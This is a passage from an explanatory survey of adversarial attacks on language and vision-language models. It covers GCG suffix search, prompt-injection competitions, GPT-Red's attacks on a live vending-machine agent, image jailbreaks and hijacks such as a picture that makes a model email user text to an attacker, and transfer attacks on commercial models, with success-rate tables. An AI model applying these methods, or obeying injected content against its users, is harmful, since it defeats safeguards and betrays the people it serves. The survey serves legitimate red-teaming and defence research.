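The probability of the phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token target has probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.004 and the loss is about 5.5. A change to the suffix that raises the first probability to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 3.2. Szegedy and colleagues had used a loss for a chosen wrong label in the same way.

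GCG then repeats these steps, 500 times in the main experiments:

1. Write each suffix token as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to this list gives one number for every token in the vocabulary, which estimates how the loss would respond to putting that token there.
2. At each of the 20 positions, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. This gives 5,120 possible swaps.
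3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each altered suffix to get its exact loss.
4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss.

The third step matters because the gradient gives only rough estimates. Suppose it predicts that one swap will lower the loss by 1.1 and another by 0.7. Running the model might show that the first swap raises the loss by 0.3 and the second lowers it by 0.2, so GCG would choose the second. FGSM, the one-step attack on images, does not check its estimates this way.

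Zou and colleagues also borrowed the idea of a universal change. To find one suffix that works for many requests, they summed the gradients for several requests, adding a new request only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They could also sum gradients from several models, which makes the suffix more likely to transfer to a model outside the set.

### Why tokens are harder to search than pixels

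Llama 2, one of the models that Zou and colleagues attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The number of suffixes isn't what makes the search hard, because attackers easily search a far larger number of images. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and a budget of 8 steps in either direction allows up to 17 settings for each, which gives up to about 10 to the power of 185,000 versions of the image.

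Tokens, unlike colour values, have no order. An attacker can raise a colour value by one step, and the loss changes by a small amount that the gradient predicts well. Projected gradient descent can therefore adjust every value at once and needs few steps. But no token is one step away from "table", so any swap replaces the whole vector for that position, and a gradient computed at the old token may predict the loss at the new one poorly. GCG therefore changes one token at a time and runs the model 256,000 times over a full search to test candidates.

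One shortcut is to treat the choice of tokens as continuous during the search, then convert the result back into real tokens. Two earlier methods, GBDA and PEZ, work roughly this way, and Zou and colleagues found them far weaker than GCG. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient attacks on text unreliable, because small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably. They recommended methods that work on the text directly, although their own gradient attack beat one defence 96 percent of the time.

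A failed search for harmful inputs is weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and Choquette-Choo (2023) used brute force to find harmful inputs that the text optimisers of the time had missed. By altering images, however, they could easily get harmful output from models that accept both text and images. They conjectured that better text attacks might give the same control.

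Accepting images removes whatever protection a model had because discrete tokens are hard to optimize. Zou and colleagues note that attacks through images often needed to target only the first token of the reply, whereas their text attack had to target a whole phrase.

### The first results, from 2023

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. In one test, the model had to output an exact harmful string. In the other, they computed one suffix from 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones, counting any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. AutoPrompt, from 2020, is very similar to GCG, but at each step it picks one position in advance and compares swaps only at that position.

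| Method | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama 2 | New requests, Vicuna | New requests, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 98% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 98% | 84% |

They also tested suffixes made on open models against commercial models, using 388 requests. They tried four suffixes on each request, one of which combined the other three, and counted the attack as successful if any of the four worked. The attack succeeded on 86.6 percent of requests for GPT-3.5, 46.9 percent for GPT-4 and 2.1 percent for Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8 percent of requests and GPT-4 with 8.0 percent. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why suffixes made on it worked so well on OpenAI's models. Longer searches could make a suffix less effective on other models,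 because it became too specialised to the models it was made on.

Attack success rates from this period depend heavily on how success was defined. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a rule it attributed to Zou and colleagues, which counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". This rule counts nonsense as a success and a fully compliant answer that contains the word "illegal" as a failure.

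### Attacks written by people and by other models

GCG failed on some requests to GPT-3.5. One member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each of those requests, and the attack then worked on nearly all of them.

In tests by Nasr and colleagues, people broke LLM defences more often than an automated search did, the reverse of what happened with images. They recall that algorithms needing little compute, such as projected gradient descent, broke image defences far more reliably than any person could, and that researchers then approached LLMs as if the same would hold. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 LLM defences with several kinds of attack. In one, an LLM keeps proposing new wordings and a program keeps the most promising. In another, reinforcement learning trains an LLM to write attacks. They also held a competition with over 500 people. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences,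 the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the people collectively succeeded every time. The two sides did not put in equal effort, since one success by any participant counted for the whole group.

Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office notices. In one, the attacker claimed that company policy required deleting a certain file whenever a meeting was moved, so the deletion appeared to be part of the user's task. Gradients help little in finding such a pretext. Most commercial developers also keep their models' weights secret, so a gradient attack on those models must rely on transfer from another model.

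Newer evidence suggests that LLMs trained as attackers can now do better than people. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an LLM trained with reinforcement learning to attack other models while those models learned to resist. OpenAI compared it with human attackers on a replica of Dziemian and colleagues' competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of scenarios, while the human attackers found one in 13 percent. OpenAI does not state how many attempts each side had, and outsiders cannot check the result because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal.

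GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. Readable text written by people or trained LLMs has worked better against deployed systems than gradient search has.

### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

Dziemian and colleagues report a competition that tested indirect injection. Gray Swan, a security company, gave each participant control of part of one document, email or web page that an agent would read. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

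In total, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Averaged across models, 4.82 percent of attempts worked in text-based tasks with tools such as email, and 2.51 percent in coding tasks. (A third group of tasks used screenshots.) The researchers regard these rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about the agent.

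A low success rate per attempt can hide how many tasks are vulnerable. Across all settings, only 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes came in 13 of 37 scenarios. Some attacks were also close to universal. A group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

How well an attack transferred depended strongly on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An easily fooled model is therefore a poor surrogate for developing attacks on a robust one.

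Later figures come from several tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark that used especially strong attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a newer benchmark for indirect injection. In Gray Swan's indirect injection scenarios, attackers try to cause irreversible harm such as leaked data or unwanted payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's own rates for attacks by GPT-Red appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The system card gives the share of attacks resisted, which is converted here to the share that succeeded.

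| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, strong attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Gray Swan, indirect | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| | Muse Spark | 15 | 16.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, indirect | GPT-5.6 Sol | average per attempt | 3.77% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | average per attempt | 0.21% |
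| OpenAI, direct | GPT-5.6 Sol | average per attempt | 0.05% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | average per attempt | 0.01% |

The number of attempts affects an attacker's success rate more than most differences between models do. If every attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one attempt would succeed 38 percent of the time in ten tries and 99 percent of the time in a hundred. The reported rate for a hundred attempts is 63 percent, which suggests that some attacks or tasks fail however often the attacker tries, while others succeed within a few attempts.

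OpenAI's figures also call for caution, because the company used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and continued this approach with Astra. Good results are easier to get against a familiar attacker than a new one. Even tests of similar tasks can give different results. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. For a coding agent using the newer Claude Opus 4.8, it reports that 7.03 percent of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09 percent with added safeguards. This doesn't mean that the newer model is weaker unless the attacks and tasks were the same.

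Jailbreak success rates are harder to compare because the tests differ. Nasr and colleagues reached 100 percent in 2025 against Circuit Breakers, a defence trained into the model, but they used a large amount of computing and checked the successes by hand. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models, which puts those earlier models at a disadvantage. It also ran a stricter test that let attackers adapt over several turns and passed the model only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Both OpenAI tests left out the separate safety classifiers that the company uses in its products.

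## How can an altered image steer a vision-language model?

An attacker with white-box access to a VLM can compute how each pixel affects the probability of each word in the reply, because the encoder, the projector and the language model are all differentiable. The attacker can then use projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of many small steps described for classifiers, changing only the loss.

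### Three objectives

In a targeted attack on a classifier, the attacker looks for a change δ to the picture *x* that minimises

−log *p*(label | *x* + δ)

A VLM has no list of labels, so the attacker needs something else to aim at. Write *E*(*x*) for the vectors the encoder makes from a picture, and *D* for the mean squared difference between two sets of vectors. There are three common choices:

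- Push away: maximise *D*(*E*(*x* + δ), *E*(*x*)), so that the encoder's output no longer resembles its output for the original picture.
- Pull towards: pick a second picture *z* and minimise *D*(*E*(*x* + δ), *E*(*z*)), so that the language model describes *z* instead.
- Target text: pick a reply with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ and minimise Σₜ −log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁, *q*, *x* + δ), where *q* is the prompt.

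Pushing away is easier than pulling towards. Suppose the encoder sums up a picture in two numbers, with (3, 1) for the original and (0, 4) for the target. An altered picture at (5, −1) is 4 away from the original, which may be enough to spoil the description. But its distance from the target is 25, compared with 9 for the original. Almost any large move helps an attacker who is pushing away, while an attacker who is pulling needs one particular direction. (Pushing away does have a small technical snag. The distance is zero at the original picture and so is its gradient, so the attacker has to add a trace of random noise to get started.)

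The target-text objective is the same loss that greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses to find text suffixes, but the attacker adjusts pixels instead of text. The loss has one term for each token of the target reply, and the attacker can compute them all in a single pass by feeding the whole reply into the model. If the reply is one token long, the objective is the same as for a classifier whose labels are the tokens in the model's vocabulary. In an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the loss for the correct answer.

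The first two objectives require only the encoder's weights and don't involve the prompt. They can change what the model perceives, but they can't make it output a specific sentence. The target-text objective can, but it requires the weights of the whole VLM and some idea of what the user will ask.

### From "stop" to "go"

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* demonstrates the target-text approach with a one-word target. It uses PaliGemma 2, an open VLM that joins a SigLIP encoder to the language model Gemma 2. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the question is always "should I stop or go?" For the unaltered picture, PaliGemma answers "stop".

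The loss is the score for "stop" minus the score for "go", both before the softmax. Carlini and Wagner had used the same kind of difference against classifiers. PaliGemma is set to write whichever token scores highest, so the attacker has to get "go" above "stop" and every other token. NVIDIA ran 20 steps. The table's last column is calculated from the scores, since the softmax turns a difference of *d* between two scores into a probability ratio of *e* to the power of *d*.

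| Step | Score for "stop" | Score for "go" | More likely word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | "stop", 3.7 times |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | "go", 66 times |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | "go", 730 times |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | "go", 3,400 times |

The attack worked mainly by removing the evidence for the right answer, "stop". Between steps 4 and 20, the score for "stop" fell by 7.6, while the score for "go" rose by only 1.9.

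NVIDIA then changed the target from "go" to "eject", and the model gave that answer too. A classifier with only the labels "stop" and "go" could not have produced it. If a downstream program handles only those two words, its developers may not know what it will do with a third.

Many attackers can alter only part of a picture. Someone who buys a banner advertisement, for instance, controls only that part of the screenshot a computer-using agent sees. For such cases, NVIDIA placed a white square in the traffic-light picture and optimised only the pixels inside it. This worked on the digital image, but the patch has to sit in exactly the right place, so NVIDIA doubts it would work as a printed sticker. Attackers can make patches more robust by randomly moving, rotating and brightening the picture during optimisation, a technique called expectation over transformation.

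This example uses only one picture and one question, so it shows that the classifier method carries over to a VLM, but not how often it works.

### The first measurements, from 2023

Carlini and colleagues used the target-text objective to make open VLMs produce abusive language. They started from images of random noise, did not tightly limit how much the pixels could change, and ran PGD for up to 500 steps. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the chosen abusive words anywhere. The attack succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, one of which had safety training based on human ratings.

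The change to the image had an average Euclidean length of 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.5 and 2.7 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.9 for LLaMA Adapter. Carlini and colleagues call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, although the other models' averages are only about three to five times LLaVA's.

Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, wanted one picture that would work with any harmful request. They therefore left the request out of the objective. They collected 66 abusive sentences, mostly about particular groups of people, and altered a photograph of a panda to make all of them more probable:

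minimise Σᵢ −log *p*(sentence *i* | *x* + δ)

After 5,000 steps of PGD, they showed MiniGPT-4 the picture with each of 40 harmful requests, collected 10 replies per request and judged them by hand. The table gives the share of replies that contained the harmful content.

| Input added to the request | Abuse of groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
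| Unaltered panda | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Altered, 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Altered, 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Altered, 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Noise image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with half of the requests about violence even when the panda was unaltered. Surprisingly, the altered pictures also made it much more likely to give instructions for committing crimes, although the search that produced them had not targeted such instructions.

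Qi and colleagues explain this by analogy with prompt tuning, in which developers adapt a language model by adjusting some of its input vectors while keeping its weights unchanged. On this view, the altered image works like a few examples of an unrestrained model's writing, and the attacked model continues in the same manner.

For the last row of the table, Qi and colleagues kept the same objective but optimized 32 text tokens instead of an image, which takes up 32 positions in MiniGPT-4. They searched for the text with AutoPrompt, the predecessor of GCG. The search took about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the image attack at 16/255. They warn that better text searches might narrow the gap.

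*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks in which an outsider supplies the picture to an innocent user, unlike a jailbreak, where the user wants the harmful output. The outsider doesn't know what the user will ask, so they have to add up the target-text loss over many different prompts. Bailey and colleagues took the prompts from a public set of 52,000 instructions and tested two of the attacks on 1,000 instructions they had held back. They attacked a LLaVA model built on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2.

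They trained pictures for four purposes:

- to make the model write a fixed sentence with a link in it, whatever the user asks;
- to make it copy the user's text into a command that emails it to the attacker;
- to make it comply with harmful requests;
- to make it treat a false statement as true.

Every type of attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. The attack that tried to make the model output a fixed sentence could reach 100 percent, even though only an exact match counted, but it failed under the tightest limit on pixel changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* gives the range of limits as 1/255 to 64/255. GCG, which alters the text prompt, succeeded less often than the altered images.

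The false statement needed a different approach, because it is hard to write thousands of sample replies that treat the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome. Bailey and colleagues first gave LLaVA a written prompt asserting this, followed by ordinary instructions, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens in its replies. They then trained an image to make LLaVA produce the same probabilities without the prompt. Matching only the replies would have given too little information for training. When asked for the capital of the United States, for example, LLaVA gives the same answer with or without the prompt, but the token probabilities can still shift slightly.

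The smallest changes come from *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023), which attacked OpenFlamingo, an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo, on image captioning and questions about images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that a budget of 1/255 was enough for them to control captions completely, and that some of their target captions were fake news. Other researchers had already attacked older captioning systems, which paired a CNN with a recurrent language network.

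### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies have moved on to some newer open models, and their results are harder to interpret than those of 2023.

In December 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* compared LLaVA-1.5 with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA passes images to its language model through a simple projector, while Llama 3.2 Vision uses extra attention layers spread through the language model. The test used 500 questions about photographs and an untargeted PGD attack that raised the model's loss.

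LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4 percent to 80.4 percent at a budget of 2/255, 76.8 percent at 16/255 and 51.4 percent at 255/255. Llama's fell from 42.8 percent to between 31.4 and 37.4 percent, with no clear trend across budgets. The study tentatively concludes that Llama's design or its larger training set may make it more robust.

That is weak evidence, because a model that already gets most questions wrong has fewer right answers to lose. Meta reports 75.2 percent for Llama on the full set of questions, and the researchers think their setup probably caused most of the gap between that score and their lower one.

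The attack also seems to have been weak. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can replace the picture entirely, yet LLaVA still answered more than half the questions correctly. It may have guessed some answers from the wording of the question, and the scoring was lenient, counting an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. But the 2023 attacks made an earlier LLaVA write whatever text the attacker chose, so a well-tuned attack with no effective limit should have done better.

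Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the encoder, using the push-away and pull-towards objectives. They paired each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a random other picture as its target and ran the attack for 50 steps. Each VLM then described the altered picture in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description matched. Their budgets ranged from 0.05 to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 to 51 out of 255.

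| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Pushed away, 13 steps | Pulled to target, 13 steps | Pulled to target, 51 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 93.7% | 9.2% | 25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 99.8% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 99.8% | 26.4% | 29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 93.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

In one example, Granite-Vision described a military tank as an ambulance. The attack took about 100 seconds per picture on Qwen2.5-VL, whereas a search through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

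The push-away figures may be too high. The judge had to decide whether two sentences described a different main idea, object or action, and a VLM may describe a picture differently just because it is noisy. Zini and colleagues report no comparison with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the effect came from noise alone. The pull-towards figures are more convincing, because random noise is very unlikely to make a model describe a dog as a bedside lamp. Phi-3.5-Vision's low rate could mean that it is robust, or that the attack was poorly suited to it. Zini and colleagues had to adapt their code to each encoder, since the models give access to different internal layers.

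Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia of Florida International University worked on jailbreaks instead. Their method in *JaiLIP* (2025) minimises the loss for harmful text plus the mean squared difference between the altered picture and the original, with no fixed budget for the change. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar objective in the first attack on classifiers. On BLIP-2, an open VLM from 2023, the resulting picture looked about as heavily altered as one made by PGD with a budget of 16/255, but it produced more toxic replies than PGD did with budgets of 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255.

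This comparison slightly favours *JaiLIP*, because a penalty on the average change lets a few pixels change a great deal, while a budget of 16/255 caps the change to every pixel. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that the pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses. In one case, an altered picture of a stoplight got the model to explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. The result is more evidence of a better search method, tested on old models, than of a new weakness.

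### What changes with open-ended output

Success is easy to define for an attack on a classifier, because the label is either right or wrong. With a VLM, researchers have to choose a rule for what counts as success, and the studies above used an exact match, a list of words, human judgement and a second language model. A success rate of 100 percent under one rule therefore can't be compared with 80 percent under another.

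A classifier's output depends only on the image, but a VLM's gradient also changes with the question, so an image altered to work with one question may fail with another. NVIDIA avoided this problem by fixing the question, Bailey and colleagues trained on thousands of prompts, and Zini and colleagues attacked a part of the model that runs before the question has any effect. Defenders also seem to gain a little from this dependence on the prompt. A 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* describes, found that adding task-specific instructions and context to the prompt marginally improved robustness in some settings.

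A picture without hidden noise can also change how the model interprets a question. Communications of the ACM's *When Images Fool AI Models* describes a user who asks how to break into a house and attaches a picture from a video game. The model may take this as a question about the game and answer it.

An attacker can alter an image to override a model's safety training, a goal with no counterpart in attacks on classifiers. The attacker is usually the user, so the picture doesn't have to look normal. A defence that assumes small changes therefore protects less against these jailbreaks than against attacks that make the model misdescribe an image.

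### The encoder, the connection or the language model?

An attacker can make a vision-language model describe an image wrongly by targeting only its image encoder, which has the same weakness as an image classifier. Zini and colleagues optimised only the encoder's output, and the language models then described the image according to that output.

The language model must itself be vulnerable to jailbreaks, so the encoder can't fully explain them. MiniGPT-4 contains the language model Vicuna with its weights unchanged, and Qi and colleagues could also weaken MiniGPT-4's safeguards with text alone, though less reliably. The image makes the language model's vulnerability easier to exploit.

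Stronger safety training gave only partial protection against altered pictures. Qi and colleagues ran 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. With an ordinary picture, MiniGPT-4 gave toxic replies to 34.8 percent of them, and a LLaVA model built on the more carefully trained Llama 2 did so for 9.2 percent. The strongest altered pictures raised these rates to 67.2 and 52.3 percent. The LLaVA model was still safer, but the gap between the two shrank from 25.6 to 14.9 percentage points.

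Ashwinee Panda, one of Qi's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that the features from the encoder somehow override the language model's safety training. He thinks safety training is shallow because developers spend far less on it than on the initial training, which leaves a model able to produce harmful text. This view fits an observation by Carlini and colleagues that once a reply had begun with harmful words, the model continued in the same way without any further push from the attacker.

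The connection between the parts is the least understood. Bailey and colleagues tried informally to make a picture whose vectors lay close to those of a written prompt, but could not get close enough to affect the model's behaviour. Yet they could train pictures to reproduce a prompt's effect on the model's replies. Language models evidently respond to vectors that don't correspond to any text, and safety training on text may do little to prepare them for such input.

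Comparisons between models don't show how much the design of the connection between encoder and language model matters. In Carlini's test, attacking LLaVA took smaller changes to the image than attacking MiniGPT-4, and LLaVA has a simpler connection. But the two also use different versions of CLIP's encoder, and LLaVA's developers retrained the language model while MiniGPT-4's did not. LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision differ in at least as many ways. Bhagwatkar and colleagues changed one part at a time and found that neither a higher-resolution encoder nor a larger language model made VLMs more robust, so scale alone is unlikely to fix the problem. Replacing only the encoder with one trained to resist attacks would test more directly how much of the weakness comes from the encoder.

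## Do altered images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

An attacker who doesn't have a commercial VLM's weights can either prepare the image on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target, or adjust the image based on the target's answers. People first developed both methods to attack image classifiers.

### Preparing the image on another classifier

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow used transfer to build a black-box attack in 2016. An attacker without a suitable surrogate model can train one on the target's outputs.

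Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred such attacks and compared them under the same conditions. They used ResNet-50, a CNN, to alter 1,000 images with a budget of 16/255, then tested the images on other classifiers. They counted any wrong label as a success.

| Method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 (CNN) | Inception-v3 (CNN) | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
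|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over nearby images | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| GRA, a stronger method | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubled the success rate on ResNet-50 but made the images less effective against other networks, probably because a search that closely follows one network's gradient exploits quirks that others don't share. Momentum helps because each step keeps part of the previous direction, so a quirk at a single point has less influence. Averaging the gradient over nearby images has a similar effect.

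The table also shows that one altered picture can fool both a CNN and a transformer, which the theories of adversarial examples left open. The two transformers in this test were harder to fool than the two CNNs.

### Working from the target's answers

Suppose the target returns its class scores. The attacker picks a random pattern *u*, submits the picture with a little of *u* added, then with the same amount subtracted. If the correct label scores 8.7 the first time and 9.1 the second, adding *u* helps the attack. One pattern tells the attacker very little, but averaging over *K* of them gives an estimate of the gradient:

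*g* ≈ (1/*K*) Σₖ [ *L*(*x* + σ*u*ₖ) − *L*(*x* − σ*u*ₖ) ] / 2σ · *u*ₖ

where σ sets how strongly the attacker adds each pattern. The attacker can then take a step along *g*, as in a white-box attack. This costs 2*K* queries per step. If the target returns only a label, the search is harder still, because most small changes leave the label as it was.

A chat product returns neither scores nor a fixed label. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, made up a score from the text of the replies. They measured how similar each reply was to the text they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched as follows:

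1. Divide the picture into 49 squares, black out one at a time, and rank the squares by how much the reply changes.
2. Replace the most influential square with noise.
3. Try 200 small random changes to the noise and keep those that bring the reply closer to the wanted text.
4. Move the noise in the average direction of the changes kept. Repeat 100 times, then go on to the next square if the reply is still not close enough, up to four squares.

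When the target text was "Unknown", the average similarity of LLaVA-1.5's captions to it rose from 0.479 to 0.841 on one set of photographs. Even an unrelated caption scores nearly 0.5 on this scale, as the starting value shows. In a test on ImageNet pictures, GPT-4V reached 0.759 and Claude 3.5 reached 0.772. Both averages are below 0.8, the score at which Ai and colleagues set their search to stop.

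It is also unclear how many queries the attack needs. Ai and colleagues report about 150 per attack, but step 3 alone tries 200 changes, and a full run over four squares would try 80,000. Attacking a commercial service would be cheap with 150 queries, but needing 80,000 would support the view in *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) that querying large VLMs is often impractical because of the delay and the fees.

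### Matching a target across several encoders

Most attacks on commercial VLMs therefore use surrogates, and these can be image encoders alone.

Two 2023 studies started this line of work. Zhao and colleagues used CLIP as the surrogate. According to *SGHA-Attack*, they altered an image until its vector was close to that of a target, either a written description or another picture. Dong and colleagues fooled Google's Bard with images prepared on open encoders.

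Later attackers combined several encoders. Write *E*ᵢ for the *i*-th of *m* encoders, *t* for the target, and *C* for a random crop that changes at every step. The task is to

maximise (1/*m*) Σᵢ cos( *E*ᵢ(*C*(*x* + δ)), *E*ᵢ(*t*) )

with every value of δ inside the budget. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the target is a caption, the attacker uses CLIP's text encoder for *t*.

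Suppose an altered image has cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 on three encoders. Its average is 0.43, so the search ranks it below an image that reaches 0.5 on all three. The second image is more likely to work on an unknown model, because that model is unlikely to be a close copy of the first encoder.

The crops serve a similar purpose. At each step, the attacker cuts out a random part of the altered image, enlarges it and computes the gradient for that part only. Pieces from all over the image then have to resemble the target, so the effect is more likely to survive when a commercial service resizes the picture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built their attack around this idea in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. In the paper's full title, they claim a success rate of over 90 percent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

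An attack designed against one encoder often fails on other models because models rely on different parts of a picture. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, identified the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.156 for SigLIP and a large CLIP encoder, and 0.112 for the same CLIP encoder and LLaVA. Two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 0.111, so knowing which patches matter to CLIP is almost no help in predicting which ones matter to LLaVA.

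Zhang and colleagues got a higher overlap with LLaVA, 0.223, by picking the patches that best matched a written caption of the picture, so they concentrate the changes on those patches. The overlap is still modest, but a caption names the objects that any model has to recognise, whichever encoder it uses.

### Success rates on commercial models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested newer versions of the ensemble attack and reran the attack by Li and colleagues for comparison. Both studies used 1,000 source-target pairs, a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps.

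Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and a caption as the target. They had an open VLM caption the source picture, recorded which regions it attended to, and altered those regions first. Spreading the changes over the picture evidently matters more than choosing the best places for them. Choosing regions at random lowered the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 51.8 to 47.2 percent, while staying on a single region lowered the average success rate over four models from 49 to 35 percent.

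Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used another picture as the target. Their surrogates were three CLIP encoders, the image encoder DINOv2 and a small open VLM. They matched groups of patches as well as whole pictures, and varied the brightness and colour balance during the search.

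In both studies, a language model scored how similar the target VLM's description was to the target, and a score of about 0.5 or more out of 1 counted as a success. (Kwak and colleagues compared the description with the target caption, while Jia and colleagues compared it with the VLM's own description of the target picture.)

| Study | Model | Li and colleagues' attack, rerun | The study's own attack |
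|---|---|---|---|
| Kwak and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 52% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 35% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 57% | 68% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 44% | 59% |
| Jia and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 78.9% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.9% | 77.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 67.2% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 69.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 74.4% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.5% | 82.2% |
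| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | not run | 55.7% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | not run | 59.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 61.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | not run | 75.6% |
| | Gemini 3.7 Flash | not run | 81.2% |

In these reruns, the attack by Li and colleagues scores far below 90 percent. The reruns used different models and pictures and a different judge, so the original figure may still be correct.

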